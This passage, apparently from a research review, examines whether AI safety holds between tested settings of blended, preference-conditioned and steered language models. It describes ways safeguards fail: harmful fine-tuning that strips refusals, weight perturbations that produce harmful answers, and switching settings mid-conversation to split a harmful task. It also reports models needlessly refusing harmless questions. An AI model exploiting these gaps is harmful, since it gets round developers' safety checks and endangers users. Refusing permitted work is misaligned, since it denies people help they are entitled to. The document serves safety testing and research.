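where g is the slope and the matrix H, called the input Hessian, describes the curvature. Ordinary loss is only the first term. In an invented one-dimensional example with a slope of 2 and a change of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.25 if the curvature is 10 and by 1.2 if it is 200. Training the path on ordinary loss does nothing to control that difference.

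Along the paths, the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures curvature in the most curved direction, correlated strongly with the loss under attack. This correlation is better evidence than the accompanying proof, which assumes that ordinary loss is constant along the path and differentiates that assumption to conclude that the slope has constant size. That step is valid only if the loss is also constant at every nearby image, but then the curvature would be constant too and there would be no hill in the loss under attack.

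### Matching neurons before joining the networks

Part of the barrier may come from the order in which the two networks store their features. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, ran both networks on a sample of training images and measured how strongly each neuron in one correlated with each neuron in the same layer of the other. They paired the neurons to maximize the total correlation, then reordered the second network's neurons to match the first's, so that the path between the networks combines the weights of matching neurons.

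Alignment improved even ordinary accuracy. For the smallest network on CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of the worst model on the curve from 53.2% to 57.7%, close to the endpoints' average of 58.1%. Between adversarially trained networks, alignment also greatly reduced the drop in accuracy under attack. With the larger ResNet32, the midpoint of the aligned curve was more accurate than the endpoints by 5.3 percentage points on clean images and 1.3 on attacked ones. Tatro and colleagues conclude that the barrier between resistant networks is mostly an artefact of neuron order.

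Their experiments don't fully support that conclusion, because they trained the curves to keep loss under attack low, whereas Zhao and colleagues' main result concerns curves trained on ordinary loss. When Zhao and colleagues trained a curve on loss under attack, the barrier between two resistant networks disappeared even though the networks had not been aligned. A more direct test would be to align two resistant networks and then train the curve on ordinary loss alone.

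Models fine-tuned from the same starting model mostly keep the same neuron order, so they should largely avoid barriers caused by mismatched neuron order. This is an inference, because both groups measured robustness between separately trained networks. A shared starting model also does not keep curvature constant. Zhao and colleagues found that the barrier between an ordinary network and an attack-resistant one remained even when they trained the path to resist attack. Tatro and colleagues did not test such mixed pairs, which are the closest match to blending a base model with its safety-trained version.

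### Safety basins in language models

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, mapped the surroundings of four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a random number for every weight, then rescale these numbers so that in each layer their overall size matches that of the layer's own weights.
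2. Add α times the result to the model, for values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. At α = 0.1, each layer moves by a tenth of its own size.
3. Give each altered model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and count an attack as successful if the answer contains no known refusal phrase.

The attack success rate barely changed near the original model, but further out it rose almost all at once. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin and found one around each of the four models. The results had a similar shape with a different set of harmful requests and with a judge model in place of the phrase check. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

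Some failures outside the basin are gibberish, which a phrase check counts as a successful attack. Llama-2 produced gibberish at α = 0.5 and −0.5. But at −0.25 it wrote fluent instructions for creating and distributing viruses, while at +0.25 it still refused. The distance from a model to the edge of the basin can therefore differ between opposite directions along the same line.

The sharp edge depends partly on how answers are scored. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found similar basins when they marked each answer as right or wrong, safe or unsafe, but a smooth landscape when they used a score based on the probabilities the model gives to text. Refusal could therefore become less probable as a model approaches the edge of a basin, while every verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues argue that this two-way marking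 does not fully explain the basins. When they added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, the altered models worded their refusal of a hacking request differently, but all still refused.

A basin also depends on the prompts used with the model. Peng and colleagues summarise a basin by the VISAGE score, which is 100 minus the attack success rate, averaged over the sampled range of α. For an earlier version of Mistral, removing the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) cut this score from 74 to 21. The safe region a developer maps with one system prompt may therefore not apply when a customer uses another.

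Peng and colleagues found that small random changes to Llama-2's weights could make prompts designed to break that model much less effective, though they had only six such prompts, of which four worked on the original model. If a tester finds an attack at λ = 0.5 and reuses it at λ = 0.6, a low success rate may mean only that the attack was designed for different weights. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by designing new attacks for every model they tested.

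### From a basin to another model

Random directions rarely point towards a model that anyone wants to use, so Peng and colleagues also measured safety along lines between real models. On the line from the Llama-2 base model to its chat version, safety was flat near the chat model when they used its prompt format. By contrast, Gemma-3-12B lost most of its ToxiGen gain within the last tenth of a similar line, though that test probably didn't measure refusal.

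Their phrase check also made the base model look safer than it was. When prompted in the chat version's format, the base model sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the check counted words in it as a refusal. A sweep with this check could show a gradual improvement in safety that partly reflects how often each blend repeats the system prompt.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the models out of their basins. After training on 100 such examples, Llama-2 complied with 95.4% of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%. When Peng and colleagues added 100 examples of safe behaviour to the training data, the fine-tuned model stayed inside the basin.

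Llama-2 and Vicuna lost nearly all their safety under this kind of training despite their high VISAGE scores. Training on ten harmful examples raised attack success to 85.2% for Llama-2, which had scored 85, and to 89.2% for Vicuna, which had scored 73. Peng and colleagues point out that the model with the higher score had the lower attack success rate.

### A guarantee from noisy weights

Chen and colleagues use basin width to derive a lower bound on safety after any weight change of a given length. The bound applies to an average over noisy copies of the model. If S(θ) is the fraction of answers that are safe with weights θ, the noise-averaged score is

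S̄(θ) = E[S(θ + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

In other words, add an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every weight, measure safety, and average over many such draws. Now suppose that fine-tuning or blending moves the weights from θ0 to θ1. Let D be the length of the move, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Then

S̄(θ1) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ0)) − D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The theorem comes from randomised smoothing, a technique that usually adds noise to a classifier's input. Chen and colleagues apply it to the weights.

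The bound comes from a worst-case argument. The noisy copies form a cloud around θ0, and each copy is assumed to be either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If 90% are safe, the worst arrangement has all the unsafe copies beyond a flat boundary 1.28σ from the centre, directly in the path of the move. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by D leaves its centre 1.28σ − D away, so the safe share falls to Φ(1.28 − D/σ), the lowest value possible under any arrangement.

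For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and a noise-averaged AdvBench safety score of at least 0.9. The table applies their theorem to a few short moves and to real weight changes whose lengths they measured.

| Weight change | Length D | Guaranteed noise-averaged safety |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 0.001 | 0.83 |
| Illustrative | 0.003 | 0.61 |
| Illustrative | 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| Illustrative | 0.01 | 0.02 |
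| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, very low learning rate | 0.071 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 0.00 |
| Between the instruction-tuned and base models | 25.98 | 0.00 |

Alpaca is a general-purpose dataset of instructions and answers. The shortest real fine-tune in the table moves the model about seven times as far as the distance at which the guarantee has already dropped to 2%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tunes fall outside the guaranteed region. Their appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003, but even that value would guarantee only 14% safety for the shortest fine-tune.

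The noise measurement alone can't rule out a disaster in these fine-tunes, but that doesn't show they are unsafe. A better proof from the same measurement wouldn't help, because the flat-wall arrangement meets the bound exactly.

A blend lies λD from one endpoint and (1 − λ)D from the other, where D is the distance between them, so the theorem also limits how fast noise-averaged safety can change with λ. At these distances, though, the limit is far too loose to be useful. The original model and the Alpaca fine-tune are 3.14 apart. If both scored 0.9 under noise, guaranteeing even 50% safety at the midpoint would require a σ of about 1.2, roughly 400 times the value in the example.

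Chen and colleagues widened basins by adding noise to the weights of a small GPT-2 model (127 million parameters) during training. Under the strongest noise they tested, the loss of a normally trained version rose from 3.05 to 7.41, while the noise-trained model's loss rose only from 3.11 to 3.52. The noise-trained model also forgot less during later fine-tuning. These results concern language-modelling loss in a model with no safety training, so they don't show whether the method widens safety basins in large chat models.

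The guarantee covers the average score of the noisy copies, but developers normally release the model without noise. The released model could be unsafe at exactly θ1 even if almost every noisy copy around it is safe. Chen and colleagues suggest running a single noisy copy instead, and they cite a theorem under which its score stays close to the average. But the theorem requires a limit on how steeply the score can change with the weights, and a count of pass-or-fail verdicts has no such limit because it can change in jumps.

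### Why random directions reveal little about a particular line

The gap between the wide basin and the tiny guarantee comes from the number of weights. Adding noise with σ = 0.003 to about 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 251, which is 0.003 times the square root of 7 billion. Because that distance is spread over billions of directions, the model typically moves only 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance.

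Suppose a model is safe unless it moves one unit or more in a particular direction. Random noise would reveal this only if its component in that direction were more than 300 times its typical size, so every noisy test would pass and the basin would appear to be at least 251 wide. But a blend with a second model two units away in the unsafe direction would fail from λ = 0.5 onwards.

Testing more random directions wouldn't solve this problem. At one noise level, Chen and colleagues report 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave Qwen's AdvBench score unchanged. But the direction to a fine-tuned model isn't random, because it comes from training meant to change the model's behaviour.

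For the same reason, a fine-tune with a length below 251 is not necessarily inside the basin. Chen and colleagues infer from the lengths of fine-tunes that they are always within the basin, although one they list has a length of 359. Their measurements along actual fine-tuning directions are more informative. Safety held over about the same range along the line to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official later version of the model, as in random directions, and over a narrower range along the line to an Alpaca fine-tune. Safety collapsed quickly along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench data, while the model's scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge remained intact.

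Ability tests can miss a narrow safety basin even when the training data contains no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues compared the directions produced by training on deliberately insecure code and on secure code. General knowledge held up over a similar range in both, but the safe range was significantly narrower for insecure code.

### How far safety extends in chosen directions

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the weights of three chat models could safely move in two directions. The alignment direction is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base model, so blending the two models moves the weights along it. The harmful direction comes from fine-tuning on harmful data. The table gives the largest relative change at which each model still met the paper's safety threshold.

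| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

A single radius would describe these regions badly, because it would be too small in one direction or too large in the other. Even the larger numbers aren't enough to certify that part of a base-to-chat blend is safe. Yang and colleagues' measure ignores the sign of the change, so it doesn't distinguish moving back towards the base model from moving beyond the chat model. It also records the largest safe change rather than the smallest unsafe one, so it could miss a range of smaller changes that are unsafe.

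Yang and colleagues use the same idea to protect models during fine-tuning. Their method penalises the part of each weight update that is at right angles to the alignment direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2 to classify news articles, using data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. The penalty cut the share of harmful answers from 17.6% to 4.0% and left accuracy on the task unchanged at 84.3%. Across four models, the average share of harmful answers fell from 43.1% to 7.6%.

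They argue that moving orthogonally to the alignment direction destroys safety. They cite the average cosine similarity between harmful updates and that direction, which is 0.0006, where zero means a right angle. But random directions are also nearly orthogonal to it, with a similarity of 0.0085, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate those well. Orthogonality therefore can't explain why some directions are dangerous.

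The penalty may work mainly by keeping updates short. If almost all of a harmful update is orthogonal to the alignment direction, penalising the orthogonal part is nearly the same as penalising the whole update. The part along the alignment direction would then be tiny, which would also explain why penalising only that part failed to reduce harmful answers. Comparing the method with a plain penalty on the update's length would help show whether the direction of the penalty matters.

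## Settings supplied at run time: preference vectors and steering strength

Preference-conditioned policies train directly on compromises between objectives, so there is some reason to expect orderly behaviour between tested settings. The strength of that reason depends on which preferences were sampled in training and what the rewards measured. There is less reason to expect orderly behaviour from steered models, because they were usually trained only at a steering strength of zero.

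### How a preference reaches the model

A preference can enter through the prompt or through the model's weights. Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, puts a target score for each objective in the prompt, whereas an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" gives the objectives' relative importance. Lee and colleagues explain that the method relies on supervised fine-tuning with reward values written into the prompt. The developer therefore has to know each reward's range in advance and have a rule for turning a user's preference into target scores.

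One version of Conditional Language Policy (Wang et al., 2024) puts the preference in the prompt, and another keeps several copies of some parameters and mixes them according to the preference. Panacea (2024) gives each layer a low-rank adapter, a set of thin matrices whose product adjusts the layer's weights. The preference sets the strength of some of the adapter's directions.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, train one adapter per objective and call the method LambdaMix. With two objectives, each adapted layer has the weights

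W(λ) = W0 + c(λ1B1A1 + λ2B2A2)

where W0 is the original layer, each product BA is an adapter, c is a fixed scale and λ1 + λ2 = 1. The formula is the same as for adding two task vectors. The difference is that the adapters learn together, from answers that their mixtures produced.

When the preference sets the weights in this way, values of 0.79 and 0.80 give almost the same model, so the probability of any given answer changes continuously, though possibly very fast. This doesn't follow when the preference is written as text, and the result then also depends on the surrounding text. Lee and colleagues found that removing the description of the objectives from their prompt reduced coverage at the extremes. They also suggest that the preference has less influence on the answer in longer prompts, where more of the other text also affects it. A test result for "80% harmless" therefore applies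 only to the prompt template tested, and perhaps only to prompts of similar length.

It isn't clear whether setting preferences through the weights or through the prompt gives better control. Liu and colleagues found that setting a model's level of caution through the weights was more reliable than describing it in the prompt. Lee and colleagues' prompt-conditioned model did better than Panacea, which uses the weights. Karouzos and Aletras' weight mixtures beat a prompt-conditioned model on two of three tasks by the measure they emphasise, but on one of their larger models the prompt version responded more to the preference than Panacea did. The details of training seem to matter at least as much as the choice between weights and prompt.

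### Which preferences training covers

During training, software draws a preference for each prompt, and the distribution of these draws determines how much training the model gets at each setting. A common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its symmetric form has one parameter, the concentration. When the concentration is 1, all preferences are equally likely. Lower values favour uneven preferences, and higher values favour balanced ones. For two objectives, the shares of draws are as follows.

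| Concentration | One objective has a weight below 10% | Both weights are between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Lee and colleagues trained models with each of these values. Of the three, a concentration of 5 was best for trading off harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model's range collapsed. They report that other researchers had the same difficulty. One earlier method worked best at 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another, and Wang and colleagues found prompt-conditioned policies particularly sensitive to the choice.

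Conditional Language Policy uses a concentration of 1, which means it draws preferences uniformly. Panacea also draws uniformly but adds extra weight to the pure preferences at the corners, and Rewards-in-Context uses the combinations of scores that occur in its data. Testers would benefit from finding out which distribution a model's developer used and adding extra tests for preferences that were rare in training. With a concentration of 5, for example, a preference of 95% helpful and 5% harmless gets almost no training.

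Tests cover far fewer settings than training does.

| Study | Preferences in training | Settings tested | How the study reports harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, two objectives | Continuous, from a distribution that changes during training | 11 | Average reward on a plotted curve, with summary numbers in tables |
| Lee and colleagues, three objectives | The same | 13 | Average reward on a plotted surface |
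| Karouzos and Aletras | A range that widens from an even split | 11 | Average score plotted for each setting, with full numbers in an appendix |
| Liu and colleagues | A continuous interval of risk levels | Several, including levels absent from training | Safety score at each level |

The eleven settings run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a grid that Karouzos and Aletras took from the Panacea paper. These harmlessness measurements are all average scores from reward models rather than rates with a pass mark, so a developer would still have to decide what score counts as safe.

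### What a summary number can hide

Researchers mostly judge preference-conditioned models by their Pareto front, the set of best compromises between the objectives. They plot average helpfulness against average harmlessness for each tested setting, and often summarize the front by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a reference point.

A very unsafe setting can have almost no effect on this area, the hypervolume. In an invented example, five settings have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1), and the reference point is (0, 0). The hypervolume is 15. If harmlessness at the middle setting falls from 3 to 2, the hypervolume drops to 14, and it stays there even if harmlessness falls to −50, because the neighbouring settings already cover the rest of the area. Adding a sixth setting at (2.5, −50) would not change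 the hypervolume.

Lee and colleagues place the reference point slightly below the lowest score that any method reached on each objective. If a method scored very badly at one setting, it would therefore lower the reference point and increase every method's hypervolume, including its own.

Averaging over settings has a different weakness, which Lee and colleagues state as a lemma. Suppose a share s of the preferences lies in a hard region, and a change in training lowers the score by Δ there and raises it by Δ everywhere else. The average changes by (1 − 2s)Δ, so training on the average favours the change whenever s is below one half. With s = 5% and Δ = 2, the average improves by 1.8 while the hard region gets worse by 2.

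### Training on the preferences a model serves worst

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed MAESTRO, which trains a model on the preferences it currently serves badly. Let J(θ, w) be the list of average rewards that a model with weights θ earns when given preference w. MAESTRO looks for

max over θ, min over a, of the average of w · J(θ, w), with w drawn from Dir(a)

where Dir(a) is a Dirichlet distribution with one concentration per objective. Each round of training has three steps:

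1. The software draws preferences for eight prompts from the current distribution, generates answers and scores them.
2. It shifts the distribution towards preferences with low weighted scores. For this step it replaces each reward with an approximate rank within the batch, so that an objective with larger numbers doesn't dominate.
3. It draws preferences for 64 prompts from the new distribution and updates the model to raise the weighted reward.

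Lee and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B. They compared it with rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context, Panacea and Bone Soups, a variant of rewarded soups whose experts each train on a 70/30 mixture of rewards. They also trained eleven separate models, one for each tested preference. The table shows results for harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful questions. The "worst score" is the lowest weighted reward among the eleven settings.

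| Method | Worst score | Hypervolume | Training cost (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 10.59 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 9.48 | at least 18.78 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 7.72 | 20.37 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.293 | 8.79 | 18.53 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | 6.60 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO matched or beat the Pareto front of the eleven separate models, which took 101.94 GPU hours. Its worst score was the best of the five when humour was traded off against helpfulness, but only fourth on a summarisation task, where the two objectives barely conflict.

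These results support choosing training preferences adaptively, but they are weaker evidence about safety than the phrase "worst score" suggests. The score is a weighted sum, so harmlessness hardly counts when the user gives it little weight. Suppose a model scores −5 on harmlessness and 3 on helpfulness when the weights are 10% and 90%, which gives a weighted score of 2.2. If it scores 1 on both at an even split, its weighted score there is 1, so the method directs training towards the even split even though the model is much less harmless at the other setting. A developer could use the same procedure to search for unsafe settings by using only the harmlessness score in step 2.

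MAESTRO also can't concentrate its draws on a very narrow range of preferences, because Lee and colleagues cap each concentration parameter at 100. If the model fails only on preferences between 0.495 and 0.505, only about 11% of draws would land there even at that cap. A Dirichlet distribution also can't have two separate peaks between the ends, so MAESTRO can't target two separate ranges of failures there at once.

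The worst score covers only the eleven tested preferences, and the theory doesn't establish how the model performs between them. Lee and colleagues prove that if one model comes within δ of the best achievable score at every preference, it is also within δ of the best possible worst-case result. As they point out, the largest shortfall measured on a grid is only a lower bound on δ, so testing a grid of preferences can't show that a model meets this condition.

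On a second dataset, HH-RLHF, the harmlessness reward used in training favoured needless refusals. Models with a high harmlessness weight refused questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. When Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models not used in training, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed. A setting can therefore look safe mainly because the same reward model was used for training and testing.

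### Averages and single prompts in LambdaMix

Karouzos and Aletras count reversals, the steps between neighbouring settings at which an objective gets more weight but its average score falls. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts for testing helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix with Qwen3.5-9B had one reversal in helpfulness and none in harmlessness. Average harmlessness across the eleven settings was therefore lowest at the end of the range where harmlessness has no weight. A prompt-conditioned version had three reversals in helpfulness and two in harmlessness.

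The harmlessness score on a single prompt can dip between settings even when the average stays steady. Karouzos and Aletras show the model's answers to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declines and offers ethical strategies, scoring 10.6 for harmlessness. At an even split, it explains how sellers exploit scarcity, and the score drops to 5.8. With all the weight on helpfulness, it describes how a high "original price" makes a discount look better, scoring 7.8. If the pass mark were 7, both ends would pass and the midpoint would fail. The example has only one answer per setting, to one mild question, so it doesn't show how common such dips are.

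Small changes in training can change the shape of the curve. In another task, models rewrite comments to remove clues about the writer's age, job or other attributes while keeping the original wording. The privacy score is the share of cases in which a judge model finds no support for the true attribute. For Qwen3.6-27B, standardising the rewards before combining them removed three reversals in this score. It also produced a plateau, where five of the eleven settings gave the same pair of scores.

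The more a model responds to the preference, the more testing it needs. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average harmlessness of LambdaMix varied by 1.98 points across the preference range, compared with 0.38 for the prompt-conditioned model. Users want that wider variation, but it leaves room for about five times as much change between tested settings. The responsiveness comes from training the adapter mixture and the reward weights together. Harmlessness varied by only 0.17 points when Karouzos and Aletras held the mixture fixed during training, and by 0.11 when they held the reward weights fixed.

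Their ethics statement warns that users could lower the weight on harmlessness and recommends testing the available settings for harmful output before deployment and restricting them where necessary.

### Conditioning on a level of caution

Liu and colleagues condition a model on a risk level q. Training scores only the worst fraction q of the model's answers, so a smaller q makes the model more cautious. Their main experiments use a very small model, Pythia-70M, with further tests on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that one conditioned model performs about as well as separate models trained for each level, and that at levels absent from training it matches or beats alternatives such as blending the outputs of separately trained models.

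They also prove a bound for untrained levels. Suppose neighbouring training levels are at most h apart, and the model is within δ of the best achievable score at each one. Its shortfall at any level in the interval is then at most

δ + 2Lh

where L is a rate-of-change bound. The factor of two allows both the best achievable score and the model's own score to change between training levels. This is a covering argument, and it is only useful if L is known. It also limits how far the model falls short of the best possible, and the best possible may still be unsafe.

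The cautious end of the range needs the closest spacing. For a fixed set of answers, the average of the worst fraction q changes at the rate

(score of the borderline answer − average of the worst fraction) / q

per unit of q. If the difference in the numerator is one point, the rate is 2 at q = 0.5 and 20 at q = 0.05. An evenly spaced grid of levels therefore gives the weakest guarantee for the users who ask for the most caution. In practice the answers change with q as well, which can make the true rate higher or lower.

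### Steering strength: a peak, an erratic curve and a smooth one

Studies of steering strength from 2026 disagree about the shape of the curve. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B towards refusal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active while the model refused a hacking request, picked the most effective one, and added its direction at a single layer with strength α.

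As the steering strength α increased, refusals of unsafe requests rose, peaked when α was about 0.3 to 0.5, and then fell almost to zero. The table gives refusal rates for Qwen3-4B, in per cent, without steering and at a strength near the peak.

| Test set | Unsafe requests, unsteered | Unsafe requests, steered | Safe requests, unsteered | Safe requests, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 68.5 | 95.0 | 3.2 | 51.6 |
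| WildGuard | 40.5 | 54.9 | 4.4 | 30.7 |
| Mixed set | 76.0 | 93.0 | 0.8 | 28.5 |

He and colleagues put the peak for this model at 90–95%, which matches the results on two of the test sets but not on WildGuard. The steered model is also much less useful, since it refuses about half of XSTest's safe requests.

Someone who tested this model only at strengths of 0 and 0.4 would see it refuse more unsafe requests at 0.4 but would not see the collapse at higher strengths.

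Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) report that the effect of steering on refusals in these models was extremely sensitive to steering strength and neither monotonic nor predictable, perhaps because refusal occupies a curved region of the model's internal space.

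In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) found a much simpler pattern in three models that answer questions about images. They instructed the models to abstain when unsure, which made the models decline many questions they could have answered. They then computed the average difference in hidden state between abstaining and answering, and added it to the hidden state or subtracted it at different strengths. The abstention rate usually changed smoothly and in one direction as the strength varied. The table gives abstention rates in per cent for two of the models on three sets of questions.

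| Model and question set | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-v2 | 9 | 32 | 45 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 5 | 28 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 1 | 56 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 33 | 44 | 50 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 30 | 40 | 43 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 10 | 36 | 40 |

The values in every row rise, but none rise linearly. On POPE, Qwen3-VL's abstention changes by 55 points on the negative side of zero and by 9 on the positive side, so a slope measured on the positive side would badly underestimate the change on the other.

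A smooth change in abstention can also come with a change in accuracy. On GQA, changing Qwen3-VL's steering strength from 0 to −1 cut abstention by 23 points, while correct answers rose by 10 points and wrong answers by 13. If the model must avoid wrong answers, this change makes it less safe even though abstention changes smoothly.

### Why the curves may differ

These results may conflict less than they seem to. A strength of 1 means something different in each study. Gupta and Chakraborty's unit is the full average difference between abstaining and answering, while He and colleagues multiply the direction that their autoencoder learned for one feature. Gupta and Chakraborty also say that moderate strengths raised abstention substantially without badly damaging the output. Their smoothly rising curve could turn downward at higher strengths, like the one in He and colleagues' results.

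He and colleagues attribute the falling side to damage from strong steering, which disturbs the model's internal state so much that it can no longer reason properly. This is an extreme case of what Fan and colleagues call over-steering. When He and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with a random, irrelevant feature as a control, refusals of unsafe requests fell from 68.5% to 2.3% on XSTest and from 76.0% to 1.2% on the mixed set, which supports their explanation.

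The scoring makes it hard to tell how dangerous the collapse is, because He and colleagues use a phrase check that counts gibberish as a failure to refuse, as it did in the safety-basin tests. In this invented example, steering makes coherent answers more likely to be refusals but eventually makes the output incoherent.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Share of coherent answers that refuse | Measured refusal rate | Coherent harmful answers |
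|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 85% | 84% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 97% | 96% | 93% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 99% | 59% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

As steering strength increases, the measured refusal rate peaks and then collapses, yet harmful answers fall at every step. The real models may instead start complying with harmful requests at high strengths, which would produce the same refusal curve. A judge that labels refusals, harmful answers and incoherent text separately could distinguish the two cases.

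Declining an answerable question about a photograph is also a different behaviour from refusing a harmful request, and Gupta and Chakraborty's abstention check counts phrases such as "not visible" and "unclear". Their direction is an average over many examples, whereas He and colleagues found their feature with one, and a direction based on so little data may carry more unrelated content. Testing both kinds of direction on one model, with the same judge and with strengths scaled to the size of the model's hidden state, would show how much each difference contributes. Until then, a smooth curve for one model, direction and range of strengths is weak evidence about other models, directions or ranges.

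### Changing the setting during a conversation

These tests all hold the setting fixed, but an adjustable model's setting can change during use. Lee and colleagues describe a 2026 decoding method by Son and colleagues that recalculates a worst-case set of preference weights at every step of an answer, so the user doesn't have to state a preference.

A user can also change the setting between messages. Suppose a harmful task takes two messages. At one setting the model helps with the first part and refuses the second, and at another it does the reverse. The model doesn't complete the task at either setting, but a user who switches settings between messages gets both parts. The model's input also includes its earlier answers, so help given at a permissive setting could make it more likely to continue after the user selects a stricter one. Using the slow-variation condition from gain scheduling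 to rule this out would require equations for the model.

Testing every sequence of settings quickly becomes impractical. A five-message conversation with eleven available settings has 161,051 possible sequences. Testing only the sequences with a single switch reduces that to 440. A developer could start with switches from the most permissive setting to the strictest, where help already given in the conversation is most likely to undermine a later refusal.

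## What developers test and what rules ask

Several language model companies also blend weights, but they do it before release, so users receive a single fixed model. In commercial products, users more often adjust how long the model reasons before it answers, or its standing instructions.

### Merges fixed before release

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta averaged models trained with different data and training options. It did this for the reward models, after supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers), and after direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers). *Command A* (2025) describes merging as a core part of Cohere's training process. Cohere's teams can train experts in different domains independently, and the merged model stays close to each expert's ability.

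Other merges combine models that are already very close together. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The six checkpoints span about 8 billion tokens of training, and later ones count for more. The developers found the average consistently stronger than any single one of them. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports tests of several such averages, including one of 13 checkpoints and one of 16. The developers found small gains in German but kept an unmerged checkpoint as their main base model.

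A fixed merge has no untested settings if the developer runs the safety tests on the merged weights. If the developer tests only the experts, or only the model before the last averaging step, the released model is an untested blend. Outsiders can also test the released weights. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was already an averaged model when Ma and colleagues tested it before adding any skill.

Whether testers had the released version also matters for unmerged models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final safety evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception, had a "near-final, representative version". That version is probably close enough for most purposes, but applying the results to the released model still means inferring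 from one set of weights to another.

The problem of untested blends returns when users have the ingredients. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), which concerns models for finance and the Thai language, gives the usual recipe. Each model i in the merge gets a raw weight w_i, and its share is

λ_i = w_i / (w1 + w2 + … + wn)

In a merge of three models, raw weights of 2, 1 and 1 give shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. If a developer publishes the original models along with the merged one, anyone can change the raw weights and run a blend that the developer never tested. People can also make untested blends of a base model and its chat version when a company publishes both, as Google did with Gemma. A lack of reported accidents with home-made blends is weak evidence that they are safe, since someone has to measure a failure before anyone can report it.

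### Levels that users choose

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and many let the user choose how much effort goes into it. The effort setting selects one behaviour from a family without changing the weights, so the question of whether the model is safe at untested settings applies here too.

Effort usually comes in a few named levels. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, on a pair of models that classify content, lists low, medium and high. Anthropic's system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an "effort" parameter. Some products have a switch instead. Grok 4.20 can run in two modes, one of them with a single agent, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

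A developer can test all six combinations of three effort levels and two modes. But an interface that accepted any whole number of reasoning tokens from 1,000 to 32,000 would have 31,001 settings, and the developer would have to infer the results for most of them.

Developers don't necessarily test every level, even when there are only a few. GPT-5.5 Pro is a version of GPT-5.5 that uses extra computation in parallel. 4o4-ai.pages.dev, a blog that quotes the GPT-5.5 system card, reports that most safety claims about Pro are based on tests of the ordinary model. OpenAI tests Pro separately "in certain cases", where the extra computation "could materially impact the relevant risks" or the safeguards needed. This is a sensible way to save work, but it depends on someone judging correctly, before testing, which risks the extra computation affects.

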